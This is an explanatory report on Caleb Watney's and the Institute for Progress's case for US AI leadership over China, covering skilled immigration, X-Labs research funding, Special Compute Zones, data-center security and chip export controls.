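# Caleb Watney on US–China AI competition: talent, compute and science

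## Watney's argument and how it developed

Caleb Watney is a US policy analyst who works on science funding, skilled immigration and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021 he and Alec Stapp founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, and he was its co-CEO until 2026. He and his IFP colleagues argue that the United States can keep its AI leadership if the federal government stops holding back the skilled people, research institutions and "compute" that AI depends on. AI leadership here means having the most capable models and the strongest means of building and using them, and compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models.

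The federal government influences all of these inputs. It decides how many foreign researchers may stay in the country, how fast a data center gets its permits and which science receives public money. Since October 2022 it has also used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. IFP presents much of this as a contest with China. Watney's own interest in the inputs began earlier, with a worry about American startups.

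### Career and the Institute for Progress

Watney earned a master's degree in economics at George Mason University and, according to the Mercatus Center's profile *Caleb Watney*, held a fellowship at Mercatus, the university's free-market research center, from 2015 to 2017. He then led work on emerging technologies at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. R Street's list of his work ranges from driverless cars and telemedicine to comments for the Commerce Department on controls for emerging technologies, so he dealt with export policy early in his career. He next became director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats.

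Stapp and Watney (2022), in *Progress is a policy choice*, launched the Institute for Progress (IFP) on January 20, 2022 with a mission to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future". They focused on domestic problems, arguing that productivity growth had been declining since the 1970s and that the country could no longer build a solar plant or a subway extension without a fight. According to IFP's profile *Caleb Watney*, he oversaw its teams on high-skilled immigration, emerging technology and metascience, the study of how to fund and organize science better. IFP judges itself by "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes in policy that would not have happened without it. It writes to get a particular agency or committee to act, so its emphasis probably shifts with the reader.

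IFP takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that, according to InfluenceWatch, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* (2021) lists $2,215,000, and its *Institute for Progress* (2023) lists another $9,341,660, split into three grants over three years. Both amounts came from Open Philanthropy's innovation policy program.

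In July 2026 Watney became managing director of public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving. He leads its work on US AI policy, its Abundance & Growth Fund and its government relations (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He remains on IFP's board. In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving praises the "incredible track record" of IFP, which it helped to start.

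### Three inputs, for the sake of startups

In *Reducing Entry Barriers in the Development and Application of AI*, Watney (2018) applied the production function, a concept from economics, to AI. Output depends on a handful of inputs, so a shortage of one can limit it. For AI, he identified skilled analysts, data and specialized hardware.

At the time, many people feared that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple would end up owning the AI that runs the economy. Others wondered why AI was spreading so slowly through ordinary industries. Watney traced both problems to scarce inputs. When there are too few machine-learning engineers, the richest firms outbid everyone else for them and put them to work on new systems. A startup can't match the salaries, and a manufacturer that only wants to apply existing methods can't justify the cost of trying. Increasing the supply would expose the incumbents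 to more competition and help the technology spread faster.

He thought skilled people were "perhaps the single biggest bottleneck". Typical specialists at top technology firms earned between $300,000 and $500,000. American universities had 58,000 graduate students in computer science in 2015, 79 percent of them from abroad, but the visa system let only a fraction stay to work. Watney's best evidence that this hurt startups in particular came from a draft study of PhD students in science and engineering. Before graduation, the foreign students were 45 percent more likely than the Americans to be interested in working for a startup, but afterward they were 50 percent less likely to work for one. The study could not show that visas caused the reversal, but a startup has no department to handle the paperwork, and if it fails, its foreign employees may lose their right to work. Watney proposed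 easier visas and letting companies deduct the full cost of retraining their staff in AI.

He granted that the big platforms had an advantage in data, since their services collect consumer information that nobody else can get, but he didn't think it was decisive. Past a certain point, each additional piece of data improves a model's predictions by less, so a small firm with adequate data and a better algorithm can sometimes win. He wanted the government to publish more of its own datasets, as it had with weather-satellite data, and to clarify whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use.

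Watney worried least about hardware. Chips were becoming more specialized, which raised the fixed cost of entering the field, but cloud companies had begun to rent them out, so a startup could pay by the month instead of buying its own. He mostly advised the government to leave this market alone.

Watney also used this reasoning to oppose breaking up the technology giants. If the critics had misjudged the industry, he argued, a breakup would wreck some of the most productive firms in the economy. Lowering the cost of inputs is less risky, because newcomers displace the incumbents only where they are better.

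China appears in the paper mainly as the home country of many of the graduate students, as a place where chips are made, along with Taiwan, and as the other party to a trade dispute that might make chips harder for small American firms to obtain. It hardly figures as a rival. Watney left the national security case for making chips at home outside the paper's scope. Near the end, he mentioned in one sentence that the United States is competing with other nations to be the best place to develop AI.

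### China as the challenger

Just over two years later, Watney wrote about China directly in "The Egghead Gap", an essay in the Winter 2021 issue of The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society. It is still the fullest statement on the subject under his own name. The essay covers science and technology in general, with AI as one field among several. Watney wrote that China had taken over the Soviet Union's former role as challenger and planned to lead in AI, quantum computing and chipmaking by 2030.

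Watney gave two reasons why leadership matters. The first is that science feeds economic growth and military strength. The second is that leadership helps determine the direction of technology, which he does not see as fixed. Americans built highways where Europeans built more mass transit, and their cities and family life developed differently as a result. On AI, he drew on Tim Hwang, a researcher at Georgetown University. Observers generally thought China had an advantage in AI research because its government had few scruples about collecting data on a huge population. Hwang replied that public investment could erode that advantage by favoring methods that need less data or learn from simulations. Watney added that a country can influence such choices only while it is at the frontier, and he did not want to leave them to a government that runs a surveillance state at home and tries to sell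 that model abroad.

Watney also changed his ranking of the inputs in the New Atlantis essay. In 2018 he had treated people, data and hardware as similarly important, with people somewhat ahead. By 2021 he regarded laboratories and computers as largely the product of having brilliant people. He reasoned that governments could borrow more cheaply than ever, so they could always pay for buildings and machines, but no amount of borrowing would increase the number of geniuses. The point about borrowing depended on the low interest rates of the time, which did not last.

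Watney was not certain that China would catch up. It had never taken in immigrants on anything like the American scale, its birthrate was falling fast, and its officials favored targets that are easy to count, such as a plan to publish fifty world-class AI textbooks. He thought China might stagnate, as Japan did after alarming Americans in the 1980s. He argued that this uncertainty didn't much matter, because if the United States recruited the world's best scientists and the Chinese threat then faded, it would still have the scientists.

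### From recruits to chips and stolen models

On October 18, 2023, Watney testified before the House science committee. His written statement, Watney (2023), *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, is mostly about the research the federal government should fund to make AI safer and more trustworthy. He mentions China once, when discussing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had admitted in an interview that a state determined to steal his company's weights would succeed. Watney called this "highly concerning", given how much effort the United States had put into export controls to keep the Chinese Communist Party from reaching the state of the art. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without the training run, which is the step that takes the most chips.

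In March 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) made leadership the stated goal in its response to a White House request for ideas for a federal AI Action Plan. Its twelve recommendations cover data centers, open-source models, research, government testing of models, foreign talent and export controls. IFP wrote that access to AI chips was the "largest moat" between the United States and China in AI capabilities, whereas Watney's 2021 essay had treated machines as something that money could buy.

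The filing has no named author and is not among the texts on Watney's author page at IFP, so its claims belong to the institute. But he was co-CEO when IFP sent it, and its passage on research repeats several sentences of his testimony almost word for word. In 2023 Watney said that progress in AI capabilities was outrunning progress in "model robustness, interpretability, fairness, and security". IFP's version replaces "fairness" with "verification", though the research is much the same. Both texts appeal to the public's interest in trustworthy models, but IFP also cites competitiveness and national security, arguing that the world is more likely to buy American models if they are more reliable than foreign ones.

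The filing reverses two positions Watney took in the 2018 paper. He had wanted the federal government to stay out of the hardware market and saw trade tension with China as a risk to supply. IFP asked for federal help to build enormous data centers in the United States and for controls on more kinds of chips going to China. Watney had also wanted more competition among American AI firms. IFP argued that those firms were already competing so intensely that none could put proper security in place without falling behind. The filing's request for free or subsidized computing to host open-source models reflects some of his earlier concern for small firms.

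### What Watney has signed since

On March 19, 2025, the same month as the filing, Watney published a New York Times essay that IFP later reposted as *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* (2025). The essay is about timid grantmaking at the National Institutes of Health and does not mention China. Watney comes closest to geopolitics when he complains about paperwork that requires researchers to disclose every foreign contract, even with countries like the Netherlands that pose no geopolitical risk.

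In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, Watney proposed long-term federal grants to independent research institutions. He offered the plan as a way "to maintain US scientific leadership" and warned that the country "risks falling behind", without saying behind whom. In April 2026 he gave an interview to Schneider (2026) for the podcast ChinaTalk, *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)*, whose published outline is about how think tanks work. On joining Coefficient Giving he wrote, again without mentioning China, that AI "may be the most consequential technology transition in modern history" and that it calls for "wise, capable institutions", many of which don't exist yet.

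Watney had no particular reason to mention China in an essay on medical grants, and nothing suggests that he has retracted what he wrote in 2021. But the detailed case for tighter chip controls comes from IFP and his colleagues, and he isn't responsible for every line of it.

### The argument in five steps

No single text contains the whole argument. Assembled from Watney's writing and IFP's, it goes roughly like this:

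1. AI leadership matters strategically, because it brings economic and military power and a say in how the technology develops.
2. Leadership depends on a few inputs, chiefly skilled people, compute and research institutions.
3. The United States has an edge in these inputs, or can keep one.
4. Federal policy limits their supply, through visa rules, slow permits and cautious science funding.
5. Federal policy should therefore expand the inputs at home and protect them from rivals.

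The fourth step is the oldest and has changed least. Watney was already making it about visas in 2018, when the aim was a more competitive American economy. The basic idea of the second step has stayed the same, but research institutions have mostly replaced data on its list. The 2021 essay introduced the first step for science as a whole, and IFP then applied it to AI.

The two halves of the conclusion, expanding the inputs and protecting them, rest on different premises. Expanding them makes sense even to someone who rejects the first step, since more engineers and better laboratories are worth having whatever China does. Watney made that point himself about talent. As for protection, better security has some value against ordinary criminals, but keeping chips out of China is useful only if China is a rival whose progress is worth slowing and the controls do slow it.

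## Talent and research institutions

Watney put immigration first in 2018 because it works quickly. Training a new machine-learning specialist takes years, but a foreign graduate who already has a degree can start as soon as the government lets them stay. Since most graduate students in computer science came from abroad, many of the extra specialists Watney wanted were already on American campuses. The obstacle was the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. It had hit its annual limit sixteen years in a row, and employers were filing about twice as many applications as there were places. He suggested a larger and simpler H-1B program, or a new visa for technical workers.

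IFP updated the argument in March 2025 with *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, which reported that 66 percent of top American AI startups had an immigrant founder and that 72 percent of those founders first came on student visas. Both figures come from a 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which used a 2019 Forbes list of fifty promising startups. Jeremy Neufeld, who directs IFP's immigration policy, gave Congress a newer IFP count of 60 percent in *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026). A company with one immigrant among four founders counts the same as one founded entirely by immigrants, and nobody knows how many of these firms Americans would have started anyway. But the student-visa figure suggests that universities recruit most of the immigrants who go on to found these companies.

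### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known measure of AI talent is based on who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, traced the careers of sampled authors from 2019 and 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarizes the results. In early 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

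| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working at a US institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Still in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Over the same six years, the share of authors with an American undergraduate degree fell from 20 to 12 percent. More Chinese researchers are also going home. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12 percent had returned by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025.

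These numbers probably overstate China's lead because, as The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while much of the best American talent works in companies that keep their research secret. Later counts may understate it. After a dispute over who could take part in NeurIPS 2026, an influential Chinese science association decided not to credit papers from that conference when it assesses scientists, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). But the overall picture doesn't depend on one conference. At another global AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half the papers and the United States had about 32 percent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

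The United States has been much better at keeping established Chinese researchers than at attracting new ones. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions at the time. Despite years of visa trouble and suspicion, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, and only ten had left for China. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose open models many American startups now use, so even a few departures can matter a good deal.

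The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, found that the net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, as a twelve-month rolling average. Stanford's summary of the report, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the country. That figure seems to be based on net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop may come from people leaving. The data also exclude talent based in China.

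Other comparisons of research strength are mixed. China trains more people with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, and its numbers are growing faster, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). It also leads in publications, citations and the number of patents. American inventors hold 12.1 percent of AI patents, but their patents receive over half of the later citations, although inventors everywhere tend to cite others from their own country. The United States produces more of the top models, but by March 2026 its best model led China's best by only 2.7 percent on Stanford's measure.

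The American share of NeurIPS authors fell by almost half in six years, but American companies kept the best models. This poses a problem for Watney's 2021 claim that laboratories and computers mostly follow from having brilliant people. Conference papers may be a poor guide to who builds those models, or talent may take years to affect products. The pattern also fits IFP's later view that chips are the larger American advantage.

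### The immigration proposals

IFP's 2025 paper makes eleven recommendations, most of which the executive branch could carry out alone. The best known would add AI occupations to Schedule A, a Labor Department list of occupations with too few American workers, which currently covers nurses and physical therapists. An employer who sponsors someone for a green card, which gives permanent residence, must normally complete labor certification, a slow process meant to show that no suitable American is available. For jobs on Schedule A, the process is shorter and more predictable. The change would not increase the number of green cards, because Congress caps the total, so moving an AI researcher up the queue would make someone else wait longer.

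IFP also proposes changes to the standards for the O-1A visa and the National Interest Waiver. The O-1A is for people of extraordinary ability. Its holders may in principle hope to settle, but IFP reports that consulates have turned away startup founders who couldn't prove that they had no plans to immigrate. IFP would make it explicit that applicants may eventually want a green card. The National Interest Waiver lets skilled immigrants skip labor certification if their work benefits the country. IFP suggests that the National Science Foundation (NSF) name key technologies every three years, and that people working on them qualify by default.

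Letting researchers renew temporary visas inside the United States would fix a smaller but frustrating problem. A researcher who goes abroad for a conference may have to renew their visa at a consulate and wait months to return to work. Until 2004, most people renewed inside the country. A recent pilot program let some people do so again, but it ended in April 2024.

Of these reforms, only recapturing unused green cards would add places for permanent residents. More than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized have gone unused, and IFP wants the government to issue them. The country grants about 120,000 employment-based green cards a year, and fewer than half go to the workers themselves, because spouses and children count toward the cap. Over a million approved petitions are in the queue, so recapture would clear less than a third of it.

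The rivalry with China is clearest in IFP's proposal for a "Project Paperclip 2.0", in which the Defense Department would identify and recruit the world's best AI researchers, possibly including people at Chinese AI labs. The proposal, which has no counterpart in Watney's 2018 paper, is named after the program that brought German scientists to America after the Second World War.

Federal policy has since moved mostly in the opposite direction. None of the changes that Neufeld described to Congress in March 2026 came from IFP's list. By then the government had imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers who come from abroad. Between 2017 and 2022, universities, research hospitals and similar employers recruited 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians whom such a fee would probably have kept out. The fee does not apply to people who switch from a student visa, so the most important route for AI talent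 stayed open.

A change to the H-1B lottery puts new graduates at a disadvantage. In 2025 employers registered more than 358,000 people for 85,000 places, and chance decided who got one. IFP had wanted to rank applicants by pay, but the government instead gave better odds to senior workers within each occupation. According to Neufeld, a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 now has better odds than a young pediatric surgeon earning $260,000.

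New international enrollment at American universities fell 17 percent in 2025. Neufeld cited research that found each additional year of waiting for a green card lowers the share of new PhDs who stay by more than five percentage points. Watney argued in 2018 that visa rules keep foreigners out of startups, and they still seem to do so. Only 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs do research and development at startups, compared with 16 percent of American-born PhDs.

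### The case of a Chinese doctoral student

A graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing who is writing a doctorate in an American AI lab is close to an ideal recruit. China paid for the student's early education, an American professor gets years of skilled work, and the student will probably stay in the United States. Among Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were still there in 2023.

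That figure appears in Simon (2026), *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint. Denis Simon, a former senior administrator at Duke University's joint campus in China, sees the contest as one between systems. He argues that the American system wins because its openness attracts foreign students, whose work becomes American papers, patents and companies. He therefore expects broad restrictions to hurt the United States more than China, which would respond by building up its own universities.

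People who worry about security argue that a Chinese student who trains in America and returns home takes back methods, contacts and perhaps trade secrets. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey of leading figures in Chinese AI, several of whom had trained in America or worked at American companies. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, Hoover Institution, 2026) provides more systematic evidence by tracing the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. They were the most cited group, and most now work in China.

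This shows that the United States helped train some of the people behind a serious competitor. But a sample of DeepSeek's authors can't show how often American training leads to that result, because it leaves out nearly everyone who settled in America. Of the 271 authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 53.5 percent had worked only at Chinese institutions, so DeepSeek would still have had them if the United States had turned away every Chinese student.

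Simon concedes that theft of intellectual property, undisclosed funding and illicit technology transfer are real. He proposes "smart openness", in which education and basic research would stay open by default and universities would screen individual projects in sensitive fields instead of excluding people by nationality. He points to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. Departures of China-born scientists rose about 75 percent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who moved went to China. The campaign was probably not the only cause, since the pandemic and better jobs in China also gave people reasons to leave.

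Screening by project works well when the sensitive part is easy to identify, such as a process for making advanced chips. It is harder in our student's subject, because a better way to train models could improve a translation app or a military system, and nobody may know which when the research begins. Simon lists "military-relevant AI applications" among the fields that need safeguards, but a general training method isn't an application. Someone still has to decide where basic research stops, and he leaves that to lists the government would keep up to date.

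IFP generally wants to keep foreign graduates, but its position is less open than Simon's. Neufeld proposed a special green card program, limited to allied countries, for people in critical technologies, so Chinese students would have to use the ordinary queue.

Some people object to counting the student as a win for either side. Joy Dantong Ma, who studied where Chinese AI talent goes, told MIT Technology Review in *China's path to AI domination has a problem* that the "AI race mentality" makes people see talent as zero-sum, and that both countries would gain if scientists moved more freely. Simon also rejects the zero-sum view of individual scientists, but he defends openness because it serves American interests. If the student went home and improved a Chinese laboratory, Ma could count that as a benefit, while Simon would mostly see it as a loss, reduced by the work already done in America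 and the contacts that remain.

Another objection comes from American workers, who may face more competition for jobs. Simon asserts that Chinese students "have not displaced US workers", but his evidence covers patents, startups and research output, not Americans' wages or job prospects. IFP offers more direct evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, employment of computer research scientists grew 73 percent while their average pay rose 27 percent, which suggests that employers wanted more of them than they could find. These figures are now old and cover only one small occupation.

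Neufeld accepts part of the complaint. He told Congress that outsourcing companies use the H-1B to bring in people of "middling talents and middling pay". Awarding the visas by salary would squeeze those companies out, and IFP's simulations suggest that it would raise the program's economic value by 88 percent over ten years without adding visas. The change would help ordinary programmers more than top specialists, who would face more competition from abroad. Watney's 2018 argument that startups would benefit depended on a larger supply of specialists easing the bidding war for them, so some specialists would presumably earn less than they do now. He might reasonably reply that people earning $300,000 a year can afford lower pay.

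### X-Labs

Scientists who come to the United States, or stay there, face a funding system that Watney thinks wastes much of their time. Most federal science money goes to individual professors for projects they have to specify in advance. In his proposal for X-Labs, he writes that applicants can wait up to 20 months for a grant and that researchers spend nearly half their time on grant paperwork. He wanted the government to set up 20 independent research organizations by 2026, each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. No more than 70 percent of them could win a second term, which would leave room for newcomers but might also close some good laboratories.

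The plan has four types of award:

- X01, for Excellence, would fund basic science institutes that choose their own research. The aim is to pick outstanding people and leave them alone, as the privately funded Janelia Research Campus does.
- X02, for Execution, would pay a team to remove a particular obstacle, such as a missing dataset or instrument, and would judge it by milestones.
- X03, for Experimentation, would give money to organizations that pass it on to promising people and ideas. Some would have to run metascience experiments on how best to choose them.
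- X04, for Exploration, would provide $1 million to $3 million over about two years to plan a new institution.

*Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* is Watney's second version of the proposal, written specifically about AI, with 25 labs instead of 20. He compares the labs with the R01, the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He puts a typical R01 at around $600,000 in total over three to five years, or $120,000 to $200,000 a year, so an X-Lab would get roughly 50 to 400 times as much annually. His R01 figure may be too low. If an R01 pays closer to $600,000 a year, the ratio falls to between about 17 and 83. Either way, he is comparing one professor's project with a whole institution, so the gap per scientist would be much smaller.

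Grant size matters for AI because computing and data can cost far more than an entire R01. Watney's main evidence is that several famous results came from outside the usual grant system. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, Google's GNoME proposed 2.2 million possible crystals, and the philanthropically funded Arc Institute built Evo 2, a model of genomes. He picked successes, so we can't infer much from them about how often such institutions fail. Two of the three came from a company, so one could argue that the government needn't fund such institutions. Watney replies that companies put products first and will neglect research that mainly benefits the public.

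AlphaFold is also an awkward example because its well-funded team relied on data produced by ordinary science. As IFP acknowledged in *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that earlier public research programs had helped to fill. This supports Watney's view that X-Labs should complement existing grants, but it would be a poor reason to replace them.

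### What NSF adopted, and who pays

The idea has had more success in Washington than the immigration proposals. NSF asked for public comments on a plan for "Tech Labs" in December 2025 and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, according to New Space Economy's *NSF Launches $1.5 Billion X-Labs Initiative to Accelerate Breakthrough Science* (2026). In its announcement, NSF promised up to $1.5 billion for independent teams and acknowledged that think tanks and metascience experts had informed the design. *The Institute for Progress and Science*, a post on the academic blog Heterodox STEM, describes NSF as discussing and implementing IFP's recommendations. IFP can fairly claim some influence on the program, which has the name Watney used for the idea, X-Labs.

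Each project NSF selects gets $1.5 million in the first year and may then receive up to $50 million over the next two to three years, followed by a more open-ended phase, according to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*. A typical NSF project gets around $200,000. If each team received the maximum, $1.5 billion would fund about thirty teams through the second phase. The annual sums are close to what Watney wanted, but NSF pays by milestone and chooses the research areas itself. The program therefore resembles his X02 awards much more than the X01 institutes, which would set their own direction for seven years. NSF did not include AI in the first two areas, which are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and optical components for quantum systems.

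Critics of X-Labs worry that the money will come from researchers who already depend on federal grants. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, replied that NSF is funding X-Labs from its technology directorate's budget and has not taken money from the directorates that support ordinary research projects. It added that better instruments will help scientists in every field. This answers the critics well for NSF's program as it stands, though the directorate could have spent the money on something else.

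It doesn't answer the objection to Watney's original plan, which would reallocate money from the existing budgets of NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy. Twenty labs would cost between $200 million and $1 billion a year. Watney describes this as roughly 1 percent of the three agencies' science budgets, and he would let Congress expand the program five- or tenfold if it worked. But 1 percent matters to a professor whose grant is up for renewal. By Watney's figures, even the smallest X-Lab would use as much money each year as 50 R01 grants. The plan is also harder to sell now because funding cuts are already one of the things unsettling researchers who might otherwise come to America, according to The Economist.

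## Compute: data centers, chip exports and security

Watney's 2018 advice on hardware and cloud platforms was "First, do no harm", whereas IFP asked for tighter controls on chips in 2025. He wrote about export controls directly in 2019. In January of that year, the Commerce Department was considering controls on emerging technologies and received more than 200 responses, according to Schwarber, a policy analyst at the American Institute of Physics. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Watney (2019) pointed out that entrepreneurs all over the world built their AI on American software libraries and cloud services. He saw this as a kind of soft power, because he thought AI applications take on some of the values of the platforms they are built on, including American limits on surveillance. He expected controls on AI software, or on who could work at American firms, to help foreign competitors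 and weaken the United States in the long run, even if they hurt the target country more at first. If national security did require controls, he wanted them to be narrow.

The two positions are closer than they look. Watney's 2019 comments were mostly about software and staff, and his concern about chips was that small American firms would struggle to buy them. IFP also concedes much of his objection, accepting that broad bans on chip sales could weaken American firms abroad and eventually push global supply chains away from American technology. Its own proposals are meant to reduce those risks.

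### Special Compute Zones

IFP's plan for data centers is mostly about electricity. IFP wants regions where companies can quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. At full load, a 5-gigawatt cluster would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. That is about a tenth of the 426 terawatt-hours forecast for all American data centers in 2030, a figure cited in Kyle Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a House committee by a China specialist at the Brookings Institution.

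The plan has four steps:

1. The government chooses a few sites. Training clusters can go wherever there is power, so the Institute for Progress suggests federal land, retired coal plants, existing nuclear sites and places with good sun or geothermal heat. Concentrating on a few regions means that fewer parties have to agree.
2. Federal agencies speed up the permits. They would exempt low-impact work, such as design or building on land that someone has already disturbed, from full environmental review. They would also use emergency and national security exemptions.
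3. The government helps with the power supply. Under the Defense Production Act, it can move orders for scarce gas turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. It would also help finance new kinds of power plant.
4. In return, companies accept security duties. They would have to meet existing federal standards, and the government would help them screen staff and test their defenses, since IFP doubts that those standards would stop the most capable attackers.

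The exemptions in the second step are the easiest part to object to. One of them would set aside the Endangered Species Act for a mostly commercial building project.

Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology policy, reported some progress in testimony to the House science committee (Fist 2025). The Energy Department had asked companies about leasing its land for AI data centers, which Fist described as creating Special Compute Zones. The department was acting on a January 2025 executive order, issued two months before IFP's filing, so the filing did not prompt the request. Fist was still asking the department to write security requirements for the sites, so the companies' obligations under the bargain were not yet in place. In his notes, Fist lists himself as the filing's first author, which suggests that he contributed more than Watney to its detailed proposals on compute.

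Chan is more skeptical than IFP about chip controls, but he also wants faster permits. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 percent of it was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity, but that is still a lot of power.

### Why companies spend too little on security

IFP justifies the security duties as a remedy for a market failure. An AI company that tries to keep out China's best state-backed hackers has to pay for the defenses, and its researchers probably work more slowly under stricter access rules, while its rivals carry on as before. If a company does nothing and hackers steal its model weights, much of the damage falls on the rest of the country. Each company therefore spends less than the public would want, even if all of them would prefer that everyone spend more.

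A rule for the whole industry would remove the disadvantage. Special Compute Zones would remove it only for companies that build in them, and a company that can find power and permits elsewhere could avoid the security requirements. To attract companies to the zones, the federal help has to be worth more to them than the cost of the security.

IFP's target is Security Level 4 on the AI security scale created by RAND, a research organization. A data center at that level can withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. IFP reported in March 2025 that no AI training center had reached that level. Classified government data centers are secure, but their designers did not have to meet AI's demands for scale and speed. IFP wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot cluster at Level 4 and learn from it.

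Labs can copy a model without taking its weights, even if the data center is perfectly secure. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Chan also takes the campaigns seriously, but he thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own.

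### Conditional export controls

Normally, when officials discover large-scale smuggling or a new military use for a chip, they expand the ban. Under IFP's conditional export controls, they would still expand it but exempt chips with features that make smuggling or misuse harder. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would then have a reason to build in those features. IFP cites as precedent a 2016 rule that relaxed controls on sensitive data if companies encrypted it well enough. The big American cloud providers now advertise that they comply with that rule.

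IFP wanted to start by narrowing a loophole in the chip export rules. Under the rules in early 2025, a company in most countries could order up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license. A smuggler with 60 shell companies could buy about 100,000, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold. IFP proposed cutting the allowance sharply in countries with a suspected smuggling problem, where buyers could order the full 1,700 only if the chips had a feature such as geolocation.

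That works only if the owner can't disable the feature, and IFP admits that today's leading chips are very vulnerable to physical tampering. Geolocation also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so these chips would pass a location check. The identity checks on customers that IFP suggests might catch some of this use. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

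Ordinary enforcement is weak too. IFP supported a request by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, for an extra $32 million. Prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

### A limit on chips that run finished models

In 2018 Watney borrowed Tim Hwang's distinction between hardware for training a model and hardware for inference, which means running the finished model. IFP's most specific proposal depends on this distinction. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits on sales to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for training, but it has faster memory.

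Memory matters because a model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece the chip has to read through the weights again. The speed at which it can read them, its memory bandwidth, often limits how fast the model can answer. For a model that takes up 50 gigabytes, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Readings of the weights per second |
|---|---|---|
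| Best Chinese chip, early 2025 | 1.6 | 32 |
| IFP's proposed ceiling | 2.0 | 40 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 67 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 80 |

The H20 has 19 percent more bandwidth than the H100, which fits IFP's estimate that it runs models 20 percent faster.

IFP wanted to restrict such chips because newer models give better answers if they compute for longer before replying, and because developers use the output of existing models to train the next ones. Restricting the chips would also give some protection against theft, since a stolen model is of little use without chips to run it.

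The ceiling was 25 percent above the best Chinese chip, so Nvidia could still have sold a better chip than the local one. That would have been impossible once a Chinese chip passed 2 terabytes per second, so officials would have had to keep raising the ceiling or accept that Nvidia would lose the market.

### What Washington did

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. IFP had asked for roughly such a halt in its filing the month before, but the timing alone doesn't show that IFP had any influence.

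Policy then moved further from IFP's advice when Washington began approving sales of the H200, a successor to the H100 and well above the proposed ceiling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Controls on the most advanced chips were still in place when Chan testified in April.

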